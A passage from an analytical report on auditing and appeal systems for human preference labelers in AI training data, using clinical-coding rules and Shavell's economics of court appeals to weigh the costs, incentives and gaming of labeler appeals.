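Coding rules settle some disputes by drawing lines that might seem arbitrary. Leicestershire's policy lets a coder record a condition that a doctor calls "probable", but not one that the doctor calls "likely". If a coder records pneumonia from notes that say "probable pneumonia" and an auditor objects that the doctor wasn't certain, the coder can quickly settle the dispute by pointing to the policy. If the notes say "likely pneumonia", the auditor is right, and the coder has to ask the doctor for a clearer diagnosis or code the symptoms.

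This doesn't establish whether the patient had pneumonia. The list makes coders consistent, which helps people compare hospitals. But if doctors use the two words interchangeably, coders who follow the rules perfectly will still record similar patients differently. A high audit score means that the codes match the notes and the standards, so coders can get one even if the notes or the standards are flawed.

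Even national standards don't settle every ambiguous case. The NHS's *National Clinical Coding Standards ICD-10 5th Edition for Morbidity Coding* gives instructions for such cases only "as far as practically possible". The Medicare appeals show that disputes can arise when a rule leaves a lot to judgment and a large payment depends on that judgment.

Preference tasks vary in how closely they resemble coding.

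| Question in a preference task | What could settle a dispute | What might remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Does this Python function crash on an empty list? | Running it | How much the crash matters |
| Does the answer give the correct landing time? | Working it out with the time difference | Very little |
| Is the answer under the user's 100-word limit? | Counting the words | How serious a few extra words are |
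| Does a medical answer tell the user to get urgent help? | Quoting the relevant sentence | Whether a vague warning is enough |
| Which poem is better? | Possibly a rule about form or length | Almost everything else |

The first four questions would fit into a rubric, a list of criteria that labelers check one at a time. Suppose a rubric gives a Python answer three points for working on ordinary lists, two for handling an empty list and one for being easy to read. In the earlier Python pair, answer 1 works but lacks comments, so it gets five points. Answer 2 is readable but fails on an empty list, so it gets four. An auditor who prefers answer 2 has to show that the labeler misapplied one of the criteria before marking the labeler wrong.

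The auditor might instead think that readability deserves more points. If it were worth three, answer 2 would win by six points to five. The system's designers should decide how many points it gets. If they change the points, the vendor can recalculate the preference from the labeler's existing answers.

A rubric can make the wrong thing easy to check, though. If it gives points for comments but not for clear variable names, labelers may agree perfectly while rewarding code that is hard to follow. Someone would still need to compare the results with the choices of careful people who hadn't used the rubric. A long rubric for the poem might produce consistent scores without describing why anyone enjoys it.

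Labelers and auditors also need a shared record. A coding auditor can open the same case notes that the coder read, but a labeler who checks a fact online may have relied on a page that has since changed. The vendor could save the page, or the output of any code the labeler ran, along with the label. If an auditor can't tell what the labeler saw, it would be fair to apply the Welsh rule for missing notes by leaving that label out of the labeler's score and checking another instead.

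## When an appeal is worth its cost, and how it can be gamed

A vendor can look for its auditors' mistakes by rechecking verdicts at random or by letting labelers choose which ones to recheck. Labelers often have information that helps them choose, such as whether they ran the code before picking an answer. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes a similar argument about courts. People who lose a case often know when the court has made a mistake, so letting them decide whether to appeal directs the higher court to the cases most likely to have been decided wrongly. This can be cheaper than making every trial more careful, because the higher court hears only some of the cases.

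### Who finds it worthwhile to appeal

The argument depends on wrongly judged people appealing more often than others. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, gives the condition for a perfect separation. Let $c$ be the cost of appealing, $R_c$ the expected gain from an appeal if the first decision was an error, and $R_n$ the expected gain if it wasn't. Only wrongly judged people will appeal if

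$$R_c > c > R_n$$

The panels that Cohen and colleagues tested in *Turkish Judge* overturned 54% of mistaken rejections and 4% of correct ones. Suppose again that writing an appeal takes a labeler 20 minutes, worth $5.

| What the labeler gets back by winning | Expected gain if the verdict is wrong | Expected gain if it is right | Who appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25, the pay for one comparison | $0.68 | $0.05 | Nobody |
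| $20, a small bonus | $10.80 | $0.83 | Only the wrongly judged |
| $200, access to a project | $108 | $8.33 | Everyone |

At these rates, appeals separate mistaken rejections from correct ones only when between $9 and $120 is at stake. Shavell points out that a fee or subsidy can restore the separation outside that range. A vendor could also change how long an appeal takes. A two-minute form, which costs the labeler 50 cents of time, would make it worth contesting a mistaken $1.25 rejection but not a correct one.

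This assumes labelers can tell when a verdict is wrong. They often can if the dispute is about whether code crashes. But labelers who have misread the guidelines will also expect to win, and then the appeals will be little better than a random sample of verdicts.

In *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, Schwartz (1995) objects that the separation would undermine itself. If only wrongly judged people appealed, a judge could reverse every contested decision without reading the case, and everyone would then have a reason to appeal. Shavell answers that procedural rules should stop judges from treating an appeal as evidence of an error. Schwartz doubts this would work, because a judge who knew that appeals were usually justified would still have a reason to use that knowledge.

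A labeling vendor can mix uncontested verdicts with the contested ones to avoid relying on the adjudicator's restraint. Adjudicators would form a first opinion without knowing which verdicts were contested, then read any explanation from the labeler. Adding one uncontested verdict for every two contested ones would raise the cost of reviews by half, but it would help the vendor estimate how many wrong verdicts labelers never contest.

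### What each correction costs

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, except for the review panel's error rates, which come from an experiment. Auditors check 1,000 labels and mark 100 wrong, 20 of them mistakenly. The vendor reverses every label marked wrong, so each mistaken verdict turns a good label into a bad one. Labelers contest 12 of the 20 mistaken verdicts and 16 of the 80 correct ones. Each review costs $4, which pays a panel of five judges for about three minutes each at $15 an hour.

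The panels would overturn about 6.5 of the 12 mistaken verdicts and 0.7 of the 16 correct ones, for a net gain of about 5.8 correct labels. This would cost $112, or about $19 per label gained. If labelers contested all 100 verdicts, the net gain would be about 7.5 labels for $400, or about $54 each. The 72 extra appeals would add only 1.7 correct labels, at about $174 each.

If a share $s$ of the contested verdicts is mistaken and a review costs $k$, the cost of each net correction is

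$$\frac{k}{0.54\,s - 0.04\,(1-s)}$$

In the first case, $s$ is 43%. If it fell to 10%, a correction would cost about $240, and below about 7% the panels would do more harm than good.

By the earlier estimate, cutting errors from 12% to 10% is worth as much as buying 11% more labels. One corrected label is therefore worth about five and a half new ones, or about $7 at $1.25 per label. If the auditor had only discarded the good label, restoring it would be worth about $1.25. On these numbers, the vendor would do better to buy new labels than to spend $19 on a correction.

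More expensive labels wouldn't necessarily change the result, because specialist judges also cost more. Replacing the panel with one capable judge might change it. If that judge cost 80 cents per case and were as accurate as the panel, each correction would cost about $4, but Cohen and colleagues' results don't show how accurate one judge would be.

The vendor could instead spend the $112 on more careful auditing, which would add about 27 seconds per label across 1,000 labels. That might prevent some mistakes by auditors who skim, but it would do little for an auditor who has misunderstood the guidelines.

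Appeals also correct very few labels directly. If auditors check 4% of the dataset, the 1,000 audited labels come from a dataset of 25,000, and 5.8 corrections change about 2 labels in 10,000. That is too few to noticeably improve a reward model. Most of any benefit would have to come from clearer guidelines, more careful auditors, labelers who learn more, and good labelers who stay.

These indirect benefits don't need to be large to cover the cost. At $7 a correction, the appeals would pay for themselves if they also prevented about 11 errors elsewhere in the 25,000 labels. If an appeal exposed an unclear guideline that applied to 1% of the dataset, or 250 labels, the vendor would only have to prevent an error in about one in 23 of those. But the direct gain would disappear if appeals made auditors so timid that six more bad labels got through.

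### When one verdict discards all of a labeler's work

Reviewing a verdict is worth more when the verdict affects hundreds of labels. Some projects remove a labeler and delete all of that person's work, as PrivacyAlign did after a manual review. Suppose a vendor excludes ten labelers and discards 500 labels from each. Two of the ten were careful, and the other eight picked answers at random. Adding a random label to a mostly good dataset cancels out roughly one good label.

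The vendor spends $80 on each appeal, enough for a panel to recheck the labels on 20 lopsided pairs. Assume the panels have the same error rates as before.

| Who appeals | Cost | Net gain in good labels | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful labelers and two others | $320 | 498 | $0.64 |
| All ten | $800 | 373 | $2.14 |

New labels cost $1.25 each, so the appeals pay for themselves in the first case but not in the second. Keeping a good labeler also has value that the table doesn't include.

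Unfortunately, the second case is more likely. Losing access to a project can easily cost a labeler more than $120, so even labelers with weak grounds have a reason to appeal. The vendor can therefore rely least on labelers to hold back weak appeals when the verdicts are most worth reviewing.

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) examines a partial remedy, a quick preliminary review that decides whether a case deserves a full appeal. In one example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary review shows that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. It is the best option if the chance of reversal was estimated beforehand at between about 23% and 69%. A weaker case isn't worth reviewing, and a stronger one should go straight to a full appeal because it would probably pass the preliminary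 review anyway.

Suppose one reviewer first screens the ten excluded labelers' cases, at $16 each, and sends the panel 80% of the mistaken exclusions and 30% of the correct ones. Total costs fall from $800 to $480, and the vendor gains about 382 labels at $1.26 each, almost exactly the price of new ones. The calculation assumes that the reviewer and the panel make independent mistakes. If both accept the same weak arguments or overlook the same good ones, screening will help less. Screening can also reject a careful labeler's appeal before the panel sees it.

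Shavell suggests letting people choose between the two routes. In the United States, about three-quarters of appeals fail, and Shavell expects many people would choose the cheaper preliminary review. A labeler with a weak case might do the same to save time, but only if the longer route took real effort.

### Auditors who want to avoid appeals

The option to appeal can improve verdicts even if nobody uses it. In the basic model in Shavell (2006), *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, judges can predict when someone will appeal and prefer to avoid appeals. Suppose a labeler deserves a score of 80, but a harsh auditor wants to give 60. The labeler thinks an appeal is worth the effort only if it would raise the score by more than five points. The auditor therefore gives 75, the lowest score the labeler won't contest. Random checks could also discipline the auditor, but the vendor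 would have to pay for some checks even if every verdict were right.

If the auditor instead wants to give the same labeler 95, the labeler won't appeal and the score stands. Shavell shows that when only one party can appeal, the threat of appeal doesn't correct decisions that favor that party. In the earlier example, that leaves 900 passed labels unchecked. An auditor can therefore avoid appeals by passing everything.

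Gaikwad and colleagues describe public ratings on crowd-work platforms as highly inflated, partly because people feel social pressure to rate generously and fear retaliation. Keeping ratings private reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Auditors may face similar pressures when they judge labelers' work. Hiding auditors' names should help in the same way, though labelers may still recognize an auditor from the comments, and they can't ask the auditor questions directly.

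A stronger control is to recheck some of the labels that auditors passed, and to count mistaken passes against the auditors as well as mistaken rejections. Rechecking 50 of the 900 passes with the $4 panel would cost $200, more than all 28 appeals. If 2% of passes were mistaken, the vendor would expect to find only one mistake among those 50, so it would need months of results to judge an individual auditor.

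*Crowd Guilds* describes a cheaper system of routine review. The system takes 10% of workers' earnings and uses the money to have a more senior worker review one task in ten, chosen at random. A review therefore costs about as much as the task. Reviews are also paid tasks, so they go into the same pool and other workers may check them. This gives reviewers a reason to be neither too harsh nor too lenient. But a labeling vendor that copied the levy would be charging labelers for its own quality control.

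Auditors also have to guess what an adjudicator will decide. In Shavell's model, when the outcome of an appeal is uncertain, judges adjust their decisions to the outcome they expect on average, which may be wrong in a particular case. If adjudicators usually prefer short answers, auditors may start penalizing labelers who prefer long ones, even where the guidelines don't mention length. The vendor can limit this by having adjudicators cite the guideline behind each decision, which adds a few minutes per case.

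### Appealing everything

Many appeals contain nothing to assess. *Why my dispute was rejected by the staff*, a help page for a site that pays people for small tasks, says that 90% of users' disputes contain only a remark such as "Please pay me" or a question about why the site rejected their work. The site rejects these disputes, which an adjudicator can do in seconds, but some of the users may have done the task correctly. Those who ask why may need to know the reason before they can argue against it.

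Language models make it easy to write a longer appeal. If writing one takes a labeler one minute instead of 20, it uses only 25 cents' worth of their time. At the panel rates from *Turkish Judge*, contesting even a correct verdict is then worthwhile if more than $6 is at stake. Language models also help labelers with good cases, especially those who write slowly or are working in a second language.

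British public bodies already receive AI-generated complaints that take minutes to produce and much longer to check, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. An association of local government lawyers said most complaints had become ten times as long, with one reaching about 200 pages. Some cited foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still had to work out whether they contained a real grievance.

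Complaints are rising too, although it is harder to tell how much of the rise is due to AI. Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, reports on Chris Schmitz's study of 84 possible surges in 11 jurisdictions. Complaints to Britain's housing ombudsman, for example, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. In most of the 84 cases, numbers were roughly flat until 2022 and then grew faster and faster, but Schmitz doesn't claim that AI caused the growth. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, judges have warned that AI is increasing the number and complexity of claims. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, note that a rising caseload can also be a good sign, because it may mean more people can get a hearing.

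A labeling vendor could face the same rise. If its adjudicators can decide 40 appeals a week and 100 arrive, it will end a six-week project with 360 undecided appeals, which will take another nine weeks to decide. Medicare's backlog built up in much the same way.

Some British institutions have responded with word limits and fixed forms. A labeling vendor could ask labelers to state, within 100 words, which guideline applies, which part of the AI answer matters and what they checked. That would be enough for the flight to Los Angeles, where the labeler only needs to give the time difference. The form should let labelers request more space for cases where 100 words is too few, such as when the auditor has misunderstood several connected rules.

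If labelers write a reason for each label, as Nvidia's do for every comparison, the vendor could also compare the appeal with the original reason. A labeler who wrote "answer 2 crashes on an empty list" before seeing any verdict has better evidence than one who first mentions the crash in an appeal. But writing a reason for every label takes time, and a labeler may have noticed the crash without mentioning it. A labeler can also have a language model write the original reason.

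A refundable deposit makes weak appeals less attractive without charging people who win. Suppose a labeler has $20 at stake and can write an appeal in a minute. A $1 deposit is enough to make contesting a correct verdict not worthwhile, while leaving it worthwhile to contest a mistaken one. If $200 is at stake, the deposit has to be about $8.50, more than half an hour's pay. Even labelers with good cases would lose it 46% of the time, and some couldn't afford the risk. The vendor shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because it would then profit from rejecting appeals.

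Giving labelers an allowance, such as three appeals a month, avoids charging them money. If a labeler wins, the vendor can choose not to count that appeal. But an auditor with a mistaken rule might reject 20 of someone's labels in a week, and three appeals wouldn't cover them. Letting one appeal cover every verdict that depends on the same rule would be better, though adjudicators would then have to check that the cases are alike.

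Time limits keep old disputes from piling up and make it more likely that a correction arrives before the vendor delivers the data. With weekly deliveries, labelers might have three days to appeal and adjudicators two days to answer. A labeler who is ill that week would lose the chance to appeal, so the vendor would need to allow exceptions. The vendor also needs enough adjudicators, or they will meet their deadline by reading less.

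Vendors can also give labelers less reason to contest each verdict by replacing a bonus for reaching a quality threshold with one that rises steadily with measured quality. One verdict would then no longer decide whether a labeler just below the threshold gets the whole bonus, but careless labelers would still earn part of it. In Liu and colleagues' model, quadrupling the number of checked labels cuts the company's losses from imperfect monitoring to about a quarter with the gradual bonus, but only to a little under half with the threshold.

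### Leaking the answers to gold questions

An appeal can reveal which tasks are tests. If a labeler contests a failed gold question and the adjudicator explains the correct answer, the labeler can share the question and answer with other labelers on the project. Their scores will rise even if their ordinary work is no better. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) acknowledges that gold questions are vulnerable to this kind of collusion.

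The vendor could refuse to hear appeals about gold questions, but then a mistake in the answer key would count against every labeler who gave the right answer. On one platform described in *Beyond AMT* (2013), a comparison of crowd-work sites, the customer can pause a job and recheck the answer to a gold question if many workers fail it. This can catch mistakes without an appeal and without the customer revealing anything. The platform also supports "hidden gold" to make memorizing and sharing answers harder. Rechecking only when many workers fail can miss a bad answer that few labelers have seen, or a wrong answer that most labelers also give.

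Another option is to hear the appeal and then retire the question. If an expert earning $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to write and check a replacement, each such appeal costs $20 on top of the $4 review. Labelers could also use up the supply of test questions by contesting every one they recognized. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes choosing pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. This should reduce the number of sincere appeals, but it also makes the test easier.

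Retired questions can still be useful for training labelers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* studied tasks such as marking objects in pictures, where workers can put in more or less effort. Testing workers with visible gold questions both at the start and regularly afterward kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses helped further. A vendor could therefore show labelers the retired questions with explanations and keep a separate, secret set to measure their work.

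### Friendly adjudicators

Labelers on the same project may know each other from group chats, and a labeler who hears an appeal may later need a favor from the person who filed it. The strict panels in *Turkish Judge* were made up of strangers deciding simulated cases.

A labeler's friend who decides an appeal alone can overturn a correct verdict, but using several judges limits what one friend can do. Suppose each honest judge has a 10% chance of wrongly voting to overturn a correct verdict. A panel of five honest judges, deciding by majority, will overturn it about 1% of the time. If one of the five is a friend who always votes to overturn, the chance is 5%, and with two friends it is 27%.

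Vendors can assign judges at random and hide everyone's names, but this works less well on small projects. If only six people on a project can judge legal questions in Estonian, they will probably recognize each other's writing. The vendor could bring in someone from another project, but that person would have to learn the guidelines first and might cost much more than $4 a case.

### People who don't ask

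Even an honest appeal process favors people who are willing to use it. *Ask and You Shall Receive* (Li and Zafar, 2023) found that, in the records of a large US public university, male students were 18.6% more likely than female students to have an instructor change a grade in their favor. Surveys indicated that men also asked for regrades more often. In a controlled experiment with real money, men were willing to pay more for the chance to ask.

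This suggests a problem with deposits, though it doesn't show that the men's requests were less justified, and labelers may behave differently from students. A deposit is meant to discourage people who expect to lose, but it also discourages people who dislike paying to ask, including some who are right. If one group of labelers contests verdicts more often than another, the dataset will keep more of that group's preferences. The vendor might never notice, because every successful appeal could be correct.

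Reminding labelers that they can appeal takes almost no effort, but it may mostly encourage people who were already inclined to. Reviewing verdicts whether or not anyone appeals is more reliable.

### A blind second review of every error verdict

A vendor could have a second auditor judge every label that the first marked wrong, without seeing the first verdict. If the two auditors disagree, a panel would decide. The vendor would also have to mix in some labels that passed, so that the second auditor doesn't guess that every label in the queue has failed.

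Suppose again that auditors mark 100 labels wrong and are mistaken about 20 of them. A single review costs 80 cents, and the reviewer sends 80% of the mistaken verdicts and 30% of the correct ones to the $4 panel. The table leaves out the cost of the labels mixed in as a disguise.

| What the vendor reviews | Cost | Net labels corrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 appeals, straight to the panel | $112 | 5.8 | $19 |
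| 28 appeals, after one reviewer | $80 | 5.0 | $16 |
| All 100 verdicts, straight to the panel | $400 | 7.5 | $54 |
| All 100 verdicts, after a blind second reviewer | $240 | 7.6 | $31 |

The blind second review corrects more labels than the appeals but costs more per correction. Appeals are cheaper here because labelers contest mistaken verdicts three times as often as correct ones. If labelers couldn't tell the difference, appeals that went straight to the panel would cost $54 per correction, and the second review would be the better choice. It would also be less vulnerable to most of the gaming described above, since nobody would have to write an appeal, pay a deposit or be willing to complain.

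Unlike an appeal, a second review can happen before the labeler sees the verdict, so a mistake it catches won't affect anyone's pay or teach anyone the wrong rule. Because it covers every error verdict, the disagreement rate doesn't depend on who appeals.

But a second auditor may have the same training as the first and repeat the same mistake. Suppose ten of the 20 mistaken verdicts come from a misreading that all the auditors share, so the second auditor sends none of those ten to the panel. The net gain then falls from 7.6 labels to 3.3, and the cost of each correction doubles to about $63.

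A labeler who knows the correct rule can point to the sentence the auditors misread. That helps only if the adjudicator reads the explanation and doesn't share the misreading, so at least some adjudicators should come from outside the audit team. The vendor could review every exclusion without waiting for an appeal, because each one affects so much work, and review ordinary verdicts only when a labeler appeals. Neither method would find bad labels that auditors had passed, so the vendor would still need to recheck a random sample of passed labels.
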